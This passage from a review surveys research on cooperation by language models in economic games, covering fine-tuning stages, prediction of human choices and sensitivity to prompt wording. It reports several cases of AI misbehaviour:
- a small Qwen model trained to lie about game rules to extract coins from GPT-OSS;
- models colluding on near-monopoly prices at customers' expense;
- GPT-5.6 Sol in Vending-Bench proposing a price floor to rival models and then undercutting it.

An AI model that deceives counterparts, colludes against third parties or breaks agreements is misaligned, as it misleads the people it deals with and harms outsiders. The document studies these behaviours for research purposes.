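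In a separate test, Liu and colleagues examined whether models take the future into account. They gave each model the same invented history and asked for one decision in round 41. One prompt described that round as the last, and another gave a 99% chance of a further round and made long-run points the goal.

In the public goods game, averaged over the three stages, models contributed 74% of the time in the last round and 73% when play might continue. They either didn't work out the selfish incentive to defect in the last round or didn't act on it. In the common resource game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 6 points in the base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after further training. Fine-tuned models can thus respond more strongly than base models to possible future rounds, but only in some games. In the traveler's dilemma, the prospect of more rounds made them claim less, which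 is the less cooperative choice.

The 74% is also much higher than the fine-tuned models' contributions in the 200-round games. The gap may exist because the others had cooperated in many of the invented histories, and because the models answered without first writing a reason.

### Seven stages of one model

Liu and colleagues tested four more versions in the Nemotron-Cascade family, each with an additional round of reinforcement learning. Their results for this series also show how a base model plays one-shot games. The rates are averages over the public goods, common resource, donation, volunteer and assurance games.

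| Latest training | One-shot | Repeated, 2 rounds visible | Repeated, 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3 8B base) | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| SFT | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction following | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Programming | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Software repair | 62% | 62% | 52% |

SFT lowered the one-shot cooperation rate by 15 points but hardly affected cooperation in repeated play. RLHF restored the one-shot rate but lowered the cooperation rate with a long history. A researcher who tested only one of these conditions could conclude that fine-tuning helped, hurt or did nothing, depending on the condition and the stage.

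Training in instruction following, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses, produced the largest general increase in cooperation. Cooperation rose by 11 points in one-shot play and by 15 with a long history of play, although the training had nothing to do with sharing. The model also became less sensitive to the payoffs. With 40 rounds visible, its cooperation fell by less than 1 point from the most to the least favorable payoffs, compared with 13 points after RLHF.

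In the Nemotron series, a later stage of training on mathematics changed the model's play very little, whereas DeepSeekMath nearly stopped contributing to the public good after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The subject of the training therefore doesn't determine its effect on cooperation. The Nemotron series follows one model through one order of stages, so another order might give different results.

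### Training a model to play selfishly or morally

Some researchers train models toward a goal they choose. They have mostly started from models that developers had already fine-tuned, so these experiments test what training can do rather than how the developers' fine-tuning changed commercial models.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train GPT-4o on examples from economic theory instead of human raters. They calculated the best choices for two imagined players in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, then trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each player's reasoning and choices.

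One of these players, *homo economicus*, cares only about its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the standard form of the theory, with a moral weight κ between 0 and 1, it maximizes:

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player made the same choice

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2, and defecting is worth 3 × (1 − κ) + κ, or 3 − 2κ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when κ is 0.5 or more. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2κ and defecting is worth 1, which gives the same threshold. With κ above 0.5, this player cooperates even with someone who is certain to defect, so its morality is not reciprocity.

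The original GPT-4o cooperated more than a self-interested player would and responded little to changes in the payoffs. Both fine-tuned versions followed their intended preferences more consistently, as one would expect after training on the answers. A pricing test was more informative because the training examples didn't cover it. In this test, two sellers repeatedly set prices and could both profit at their customers' expense by keeping prices high.

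With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to monopoly level. The self-interested version charged less and the moral version charged the least, though all three stayed above the competitive level. With a prompt that emphasized competition, the self-interested version priced at the Nash equilibrium and the moral version well below it. A model that readily cooperates with the other player can therefore be the worst for people outside the game.

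*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used rewards instead of examples to train the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. A selfish reward counted only the model's own points. One moral reward counted both players' points, and another penalized defecting against a player who had just cooperated.

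Rewarding total points instead of the player's own points is enough to reverse the incentive. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting always earns the player 1 more point, but cooperating always adds 1 point to the total. With β at 0.5 and each round treated separately, the formula gives a model that starts at 55% cooperation a rate of 90% under the total-points reward and 14% under the own-points reward.

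Tennant and colleagues also retrained a selfish model with moral rewards, and it unlearned its selfish play. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned anything general. It also criticizes an earlier version of Lu and colleagues' work for staying within game-like settings. The pricing test only partly answers that criticism.

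A developer can train a model to play selfishly without meaning any harm. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) rewarded each player only for its own points, as a company might when training an agent to negotiate. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families played copies of themselves in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with neutral labels and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All of the models' scores started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down toward it during training.

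These runs had no penalty for diverging from the starting model, so nothing preserved its cooperative play. Ten rounds leave room for reciprocity, but early in training each copy may learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate.

Piche and colleagues then changed the learning rule with a method called Advantage Alignment. It strengthens choices that help a player's partner when the player has recently done better than expected, and choices that hurt the partner when the player has done worse. Qwen2.5 7B trained this way learned to play much like tit-for-tat. It earned 2.96 points per round against itself, just below the 3 points for full cooperation, compared with 1.0 without Advantage Alignment. Against a player who always defected, it lost points only in the first round.

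The method wasn't fully reliable. One of eight runs in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable, and two of eight runs in each of two harder games ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs of OLMo 3 7B in one of those games broke down into malformed text.

That game, Trust-and-Split, also shows why rewarding kindness alone can backfire. Two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Neither knows at first who values them more. Models trained with their own points as the reward earned 27.5 points per round against copies of themselves. Models trained with both players' total as the reward earned 49.9, almost the maximum. But when the two kinds played each other, the model trained on the total earned 17.5 and the one trained on its own points earned 50.6.

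A large model can also be exploited by a much smaller one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to maximize its own points against GPT-OSS 120B, learned to misstate the rules about who valued the coins more. GPT-OSS, set to low reasoning effort, accepted the false claims and gave up coins. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a new selfish learner against the reciprocating Qwen model, it learned to cooperate, because cheating no longer earned it more points.

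## Are the models imitating how people play?

The models imitate how people play only partly. Base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than their post-trained versions do, and prediction generally improves with scale. But when models play the games themselves, few cooperate at human rates or change their play over the rounds as people do. A few also still play the textbook result of a famous game after researchers change the payoffs.

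### Playing and predicting

Training text contains both examples of everyday behavior and published accounts of these games, and a model could imitate either. A model that imitates everyday behavior should react to an unfamiliar game much as a person would, while one that imitates the published accounts might repeat a well-known result in a game where it no longer makes sense.

Predicting a person's choice is also different from making a choice. A model told to maximize its points could correctly predict that 60% of people will cooperate and still defect every time. The two are nearly the same for a base model, because it only continues text. If its prompt is a game transcript, its prediction of the next entry is also its move. Post-training teaches a model to answer as an assistant, so its accuracy in predicting people is only indirect evidence of how it plays.

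### Ten thousand human decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 open-weight base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. Most of the post-trained versions had gone through SFT and preference training. The researchers tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four groups of games:

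- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller's message about a product.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller propose prices for one item.
- The last group combines ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

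For each decision, the prompt gave the model the rules, the participant's role and the game so far, and stopped where the decision would come. The researchers read off the probability of each possible answer as the next word. Suppose a model gives "accept" 63%, "reject" 27% and all other words 10%. The other words are left out, so its predicted chance of acceptance is 63/90, or 70%. A model's score is the correlation between these predictions and what people did, counting acceptance or cooperation as 1 and refusal or defection as 0.

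The table shows which model in each pair had the higher score. The last column gives the median difference in correlation for models below 3 billion parameters and for those with 14 billion or more.

| Games | Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better | Base advantage, small → large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 | +0.22 → +0.36 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 | no figure |
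| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 | +0.35 → +0.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 | +0.04 → +0.11 |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The 120 pairs and four groups of games allowed 480 comparisons, but the researchers excluded about half. They excluded a pair if either model gave the possible answers less than 80% of the probability on average, because the ratio between the answers' probabilities then means little. They also excluded pairs in which both correlations were below 0.3. Base models still won most comparisons at every other threshold the researchers tried.

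The prompt format doesn't explain the result either. Base models won about five times as often as post-trained ones, whether both got plain text or both got the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. Base models also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the models were explicitly asked what a human would do. This test matters because the standard prompt puts the model in the participant's position, so a post-trained model might have been answering for itself instead of predicting.

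The base models' advantage over post-trained models at prediction is smallest in the only group that contains a social dilemma. It grows with model size there too, but that could be because larger base models predict better, larger post-trained models predict worse, or both. All the participants were also playing against language models, mostly without being sure of it, and people may treat other people differently.

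A model can predict well in this test without playing like a person. The prompt contains the participant's real history, and a base model may do well partly because people repeat themselves. Someone who has rejected five offers will probably reject the sixth. Shapira and colleagues don't identify which feature of the history helps. In the games that Liu and colleagues ran, base models produce the history themselves as they play. Several cooperate almost always and others almost never, and neither pattern looks much like how a group of people plays.

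### Single decisions and the word "normative"

The result reversed for one-shot games. Across 2,416 of these games, with about 93,000 human decisions, post-trained models predicted the decisions better in 57 pairs and base models in 14. Post-trained models led in all twelve types of game, including social dilemmas. They also led 62 to 28 in predicting choices between lotteries, which involve no other player.

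The same reversal seems to occur within the longer games. In round one, before there was any history, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From round two on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of the post-trained models' three leads in round one, only the one in bargaining is too large to be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that base models have no advantage until the game has a history.

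The two kinds of test also measure slightly different things. Across the one-shot games, the researchers correlated each model's prediction with the share of people who chose an action. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level, so a model that predicted 90% cooperation where people cooperated 50% of the time, and 80% where they cooperated 40%, would score perfectly despite being 40 points too high in both. Post-trained models are evidently better at predicting which games make people more likely to choose an action, but they may still be wrong about how many people choose it.

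Shapira and colleagues explain both results by a "normative bias". They argue that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so post-training moves a model toward what people approve of and away from what they do. Under the reward formula from fine-tuning, training makes bluffing and retaliation less likely because they earn little reward. This would hurt predictions most in long games, where people often bluff and retaliate. A general loss of ability would explain the results poorly, because it should have hurt the one-shot predictions too.

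But their evidence on one-shot games concerns a different norm, Nash equilibrium. The mean correlation between the models' predictions and the equilibrium was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. Nash equilibrium requires defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where fairness favors cooperating. But these figures average over twelve types of game, and in some of them the equilibrium is also the friendly choice, so they can't show which norm post-training instilled. Training that rewards correct answers to textbook problems would explain the shift toward equilibrium at least as well as training that rewards kindness.

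Human choices correlated with Nash equilibrium at 0.62, compared with 0.41 for the post-trained models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because averaging over dozens of people per game removes individual noise and raises the human figure. Still, it suggests that post-training moved the models toward both equilibrium and human play.

### Do larger and newer models predict people better?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their data set, Psych-201, contains transcripts of 208,021 participants giving almost 26 million responses in experiments on learning, memory, language, risk and many other subjects. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual response, so a lower score is better.

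Unlike correlation, this score penalizes overconfident predictions. If 60% of people cooperate, a model that predicts 60% scores 0.67 on average. A model that predicts 99% scores 1.85, because it gives only a 1% chance to the choice the other 40% make.

Post-trained models scored worse than their base versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Binz and colleagues found an average gap of 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Post-trained models were also less often right about the single most likely response, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain the gap.

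Across generations of Qwen, the base models came closer to people while the gap to their instruction-trained versions widened:

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-trained version |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, at most 0.16 standard deviations, and they describe psychology experiments in general. Of the roughly 110 data sets that Binz and colleagues added to an earlier collection, only seven involve economic games. Two of those seven are the repeated-game and one-shot-game data sets that Shapira and colleagues also used, so the two studies' evidence about games is not fully independent.

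Post-training can make models more or less human-like, depending on what it trains them to do. Centaur, a model that an earlier project fine-tuned on people's experimental choices, predicted behavior in new tasks better than its base model, by 0.28 standard deviations. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt made little difference, changing the scores by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

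*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) supports the link with scale. It covers 85 small models trained with different amounts of computing power and 35 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters. Predictions of opinions and behavior mostly improved with scale, especially for groups well represented in English web text. They did not improve for some human biases, including risk aversion. Risk aversion matters in games because a player who fears being the only cooperator is partly responding to risk.

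### How the models' own play compares

If models imitate how people play, they should respond to the same circumstances. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tests this by comparing games with fixed and changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Only Gemma also cooperated noticeably less when partners changed, dropping from 93% to 88%. Phi and Llama cooperated more, Falcon stayed above 87%, and Qwen always cooperated.

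The prompt called for imitation by describing the model as a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, but it also told the model to choose only to maximize its total points. The options had neutral labels, blue and yellow.

The models' partners also differed from the people's partners. With this study's payoffs, a player gets 3 points whenever the partner cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. Phi earned 177 points in 100 rounds with a fixed partner while defecting 72 times, so its partner cooperated in 35 rounds. With changing partners, it earned 248 points and defected 50 times, so its partners cooperated in 66 rounds. Phi thus cooperated more in the condition where its partners cooperated more, as a person might. People with changing partners, however, met much less cooperation, because the other players had also become warier.

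This argument doesn't apply to Qwen, which behaved identically in both conditions. But each model played each condition only once, all five are small and fairly old, and the "changing" partner was a copy of the same model without a memory. The study shows that these models didn't reproduce the drop seen in humans, but it can't establish that they would behave no differently with a population of real strangers.

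People and models sometimes respond similarly to changes in a game. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), both cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas with no fixed end than in ones with a known last round. But the models overreacted, cooperating notably more when the stated chance of another round was zero than in a game described as having a single round. The two games offer the same incentives, so the models were apparently reacting to the open-ended description.

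Models come closest to people at the start of a game. In Bin Tareaf's ten-round public goods game, people's contributions typically start near 50% of the endowment and fall to about 15%. Eight of eleven open-weight models started within ten percentage points of the human figure, but none ended near 15%. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change and one contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that gives more when others have given more fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to the human pattern.

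Even the models' match with people in round one may not be imitation. Half is also the obvious default when asked how much to give, and two of the models contributed exactly half in every run. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has no halfway option, none of twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two did so at most 7% of the time.

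The option to punish others usually raises contributions in groups of people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies, supports the claim that models often differ from people, in ways that depend on the game. The review goes further and describes models as consistently more fair, cooperative or "Nash-converging" than people. These differences don't share a common direction, since in a social dilemma a model can't become more cooperative and move closer to Nash equilibrium at once. At least two entries in the review's table also had no human participants.

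### Do the models recognize the experiment?

Models may behave like the people in a famous experiment because its results were in their training text. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to a study in which groups of models settled on shared names. A model's behavior looks the same in the data whether the model is reproducing a published finding or arrived at the behavior independently. The objection applies just as well to the prisoner's dilemma, which is far better known than the naming experiment.

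Current models recognize the games. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 published simulations, tested whether six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could tell from the instructions what each simulation was for. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall, about 91% for public goods and shared resources, and 95% for bargaining games such as the dictator and ultimatum games. An earlier test with older models gave an average of 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

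A model can recognize a game without copying how people usually play it. Bin Tareaf asked twelve models whether they knew the games, and their answers didn't predict how they played. A better test of imitation is to change the payoffs so that copying the famous result no longer benefits the player.

Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer got 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should reject anything below 40. Each model faced a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points, so the test didn't depend on how generous its own proposals were.

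Bin Tareaf counts only one model, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, as setting its threshold correctly. It was the only reasoning model in the group, and it rejected offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen2.5 7B arguably did equally well, because its highest rejected offer moved from 33 to 40, and rejecting an offer of exactly 40 doesn't reduce the payoff.

Qwen3 32B showed the clearest sign of a memorized threshold. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it 40 points. Its cutoff was close to a third of the money, which is where researchers conventionally place the human cutoff in the ordinary game. A person would presumably have changed the cutoff once rejection earned points, so the model's choices were closer to published findings about the ordinary game than to how a person would play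 the altered one.

Most of the other failures don't look like memorization. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen2.5 14B moved its cutoff the wrong way, from 33 down to 10. These models seem to have ignored the new rule, and they would not have learned to play that way from human experiments.

In another variant, Bin Tareaf changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points than defecting, even in the last round. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. The textbook prediction is that players defect at the end of a repeated dilemma, but here defecting only lost points. Three of ten models showed some final-round defection of this kind.

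The name of a game can also trigger a learned answer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told Llama 3 8B to maximize its own payoff. It cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt called the game a prisoner's dilemma. When they removed the name but kept the same payoffs and action labels, it cooperated about half the time, though the rate varied widely between runs. When they then doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged, it always cooperated. Its textbook defection in the named game therefore didn't come from working out the payoffs.

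The three larger models in that study always cooperated when they answered directly in the named game, but they cooperated 0% to 39% of the time in six randomly generated dilemmas with the labels "Circle" and "Square". People also play differently when the payoffs change, but the experiments with plain letters and colors show that their cooperation doesn't fall sharply when the options don't have their familiar names.

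Testing models on little-known games also limits the role of memory. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used the 11–20 game. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. People most often choose 17, which takes three steps of reasoning down from 20. GPT-4 and most of the other models usually chose 19 or 20. The models could recite the instructions of classic games that test the same skill, but not the instructions of the 11–20 game. Larger models did not reliably play more like people.

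Two years later, Bin Tareaf found that size did matter in at least one model family, Qwen3. The distance between its choices in this game and the human distribution fell steadily, from 0.64 at 4 billion parameters to 0.06 at 32 billion. The largest model may reason more as people do, or it may have learned the published distribution. The improvement didn't extend to cooperation. This game isn't a social dilemma, and the same model's public goods contributions ended at zero.

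Models rely on more than memory in familiar games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) redescribed tic-tac-toe and the matchstick game Nim in unfamiliar terms without changing their structure. Some models played worse under some descriptions, but no failure was common to all models, and they could often adapt. Neither game is a social dilemma, however, so the result is only loose evidence about cooperation.

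## How much depends on the wording and set-up of the game?

Changes to the wording and set-up can reverse many comparisons between models. Changing the units of the payoffs, the language of the prompt, the stated goal or the story around the game can shift one model's cooperation rate by tens of percentage points while barely affecting another's. But some differences between models persist across such changes, so the rates don't depend only on the wording and set-up.

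A change in wording or set-up matters most for comparing models when it affects some more than others. A friendlier story that raised only the small models' rates, for example, could make a positive effect of size look negative, while one that raised every model's rate by 20 points would leave the ranking the same.

### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 10 gives a player who cares only about points no reason to play differently. If the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting now earns 10 more points than cooperating instead of 1, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. In repeated play, the lowest chance of another round at which cooperation can be sustained stays at 0.5, because the factor of 10 cancels out: (30 − 20)/(30 − 10) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1).

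*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ignore the units too. Five models played copies of themselves in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas presented as a police interrogation. The prompt told each player to minimize its own total penalty. The penalties were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and 10 for a lone cooperator. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors and ran 200 games per model at each factor, spread over five languages. The table shows cooperation rates at five of the factors.

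| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×10 | ×1,000 | Range over all ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 40% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 68% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 87% | 64 points |

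Grok went from the least cooperative of the five models when penalties were smallest to the most cooperative when they were largest. Its first-round cooperation varied even more, by 76 points, so the effect doesn't depend on how the games unfolded.

Most experiments are less exposed to this problem than the extremes suggest. Between ×1 and ×10, no model's rate changed by more than 7 points, and much of the change occurred where the penalties were fractions. Larger numbers can also cause problems, however. Grok's rate fell to 65% at ×100 and then returned to 87% at ×1,000, which no sensible response to higher stakes would explain.

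The study also lets us roughly separate the effect of the model from that of the experiment. Across the 250 averages, one for each combination of model, language and factor, the model alone accounts for 45% of the variance, the factor alone for 6% and the language alone for less than 2%. The factor and language effects shift all the models together, so they can't change how the models rank. But models also respond differently to the factor, which accounts for another 18% of the variance, and to the language, which accounts for 17%, and these differences can change the ranking.

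It is unclear why the units matter. Fractions may be rare in text about rewards, or the fixed story may influence the models more when the numbers are small. Formatting alone does not seem to be the cause, since printing an extra decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10.

### Languages and roles

At ×1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in English (86% vs. 74%) but less in French (55% vs. 78%). Some of the other language differences could be translation errors, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximize a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found systematic differences between English and Vietnamese in public goods games, although all three models it tested cooperated more in both languages when contributions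 were worth more.

Each player in the study by Han and colleagues also received one line describing it as either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time as a "cooperative" player and 80% as a "selfish" one, so its average of about 43% is far from its rate in either condition. The researchers think the interrogation story may be ambiguous, since a suspect can cooperate with a partner or with the police. With the two smallest factors, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish.

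An earlier experiment used fuller descriptions and got more sensible results. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist, a diplomatic negotiator, a ruthless trader and a cunning strategist. The models played six-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that followed fixed rules, and one-shot dictator games. The table shows averages across all three versions.

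| Role | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | Dictator game: cooperation score |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| No special role | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The order is as expected, but the models followed some roles better than others. Players in the cooperative role reciprocated, as Phelps and Russell had predicted. Players in the altruistic role should have kept cooperating with a partner who always defected, but only the November version did so, at a rate of at least 75%. The two earlier versions cooperated less. In the selfish role, the November version played much the same with every partner, while the earlier versions responded to their partner's moves. The difference between versions thus depended on the role and the partner, and the overall median cooperation rate did not differ between them.

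The game text also gave every player, including the philanthropist, the goal of earning as much money as possible. This goal conflicted with the altruistic role and may have lowered the philanthropist's scores.

The effect of a role can depend on model size. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents shared a lake and started with either altruistic or selfish beliefs about fishing. In the harsher environment, these starting beliefs affected larger and smaller models differently. A size comparison that used only one of the two beliefs could therefore be misleading.

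### The stated goal

The main studies disagree about what the model should be trying to do.

| Goal in the prompt | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | Affonso; Li and Shirado; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues; Jeong |
| The player's own score | Tewolde and colleagues; Payne and Alloui-Cros; Lekeas and Stamatopoulos; Han and colleagues |
| Points over the long run | Fontana and colleagues; *The Memory Curse*; Liu and colleagues |
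| The whole group's revenue | Yadav and colleagues |

The wording could make a large difference. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's study, but only about half the time in CoopEval, which instructs the model to act selfishly. However, the two studies also differ in their payoffs and in how the model gives its answer.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the goal. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, there is a stated probability p that a disaster destroys all their savings.

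An equal split costs each player 20 units. If the others pay their share, a player who also pays keeps 20 for certain, while one who pays nothing keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so paying is better when p is above 0.5. When p is zero, there is no disaster to prevent, so contributing helps nobody and isn't cooperation in the sense used here.

The original prompt gave the player no goal, but it called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, and they still did when neutral words replaced the loaded ones. The researchers then added an opening to the neutral prompt, saying that the player was in a paid experiment and cared only about its own final cash. With this opening, most models contributed less at zero risk. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, but the opening mentioned payment as well as the goal,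 so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the goal.

When the researchers asked in separate prompts which strategy earned more, several models answered correctly at different risk levels, yet their contributions in the game hardly changed, so ignorance doesn't explain the wasted contributions. The models may have treated the target in the prompt as their goal. Even with the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. A stated goal can therefore change the gap between two models as well as their average.

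### Stories and bare numbers

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 490 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories and has each of 15 models play a copy of itself. In one story, a defense minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. The example printed in the paper describes the best and worst outcomes for the minister but doesn't tell the model to maximize anything.

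Seven of these models also appear in Affonso, mostly in ten-round games.

| Model | Affonso: cooperation rate in ten games | GT-HarmBench: dilemmas in which both copies cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 49% |

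Opus ranked first in both studies, but the Gemini models fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. The change from ten rounds to one probably explains much of their drop, because the Gemini 3 models in Affonso stopped cooperating in the last round, and the only round of a one-shot game is also its last. The GPT-5 and Llama models rose in the ranking. The stories are a likely reason, since a single round gives models less incentive to cooperate than ten and so is unlikely to explain the rise.

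GT-HarmBench tests the effect of the story by presenting the same dilemmas in different forms. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes by 10.6 points on average in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a similar game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The share fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but barely changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The added numbers therefore widened the gap between the small and large Llama models by roughly 15 to 30 points. Given only the payoffs, models chose the Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time on average.

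Size had no consistent effect in the stories. The larger or more expensive model cooperated more in the Llama, Claude and small GPT-5 pairs, but less in the Qwen3 and Gemini 3 pairs.

The kind of game and the size of the group can also change which model does best. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models wrote strategies for large groups. As the share of selfish strategies grew, Gemini's group held up best in the public goods game and Claude's in a collective-risk game. Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource worked in small groups but failed badly in large ones.

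### Comparisons that survive

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project with "members" and "investments". Llama 3.3 70B still contributed 94% of its tokens. o1-mini contributed little or nothing in 46% of its decisions, down from 69% with the original wording. This moderate effect was too small to reverse the large original gap between the models, and o1-mini remained far less cooperative than Llama.

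*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents chose moves that could help themselves, the whole system or both. The models split into an egoistic group and an altruistic group, and the split persisted under every variation of the prompt. The paper presents this as evidence of intrinsic social tendencies, but all the variations used the same simulation. The Gemini results suggest that a difference that is stable in one game may disappear in another.

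### Do models notice the test?

A model might cooperate because it recognizes a test and gives the answer it expects the testers to want. Cobben and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this. It found signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model.

This is weak evidence that the models believed the stories were real. When the PIMMUR audit asked frontier models directly what an experiment was for, they usually answered correctly. A model may also recognize a game without mentioning it, so *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* treats all its recognition rates as lower bounds. In that paper's disguised games of tic-tac-toe, only Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently named the original game under every disguise.

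### From games to a simulated business

The company Andon Labs tests models in Vending-Bench, a longer task in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. In the Arena version, several models compete. The goal is to maximize the money balance over time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed as drink sellers in a July 2026 contest. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the sellers $1.50, for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, since each can win customers by charging a cent less than the others.

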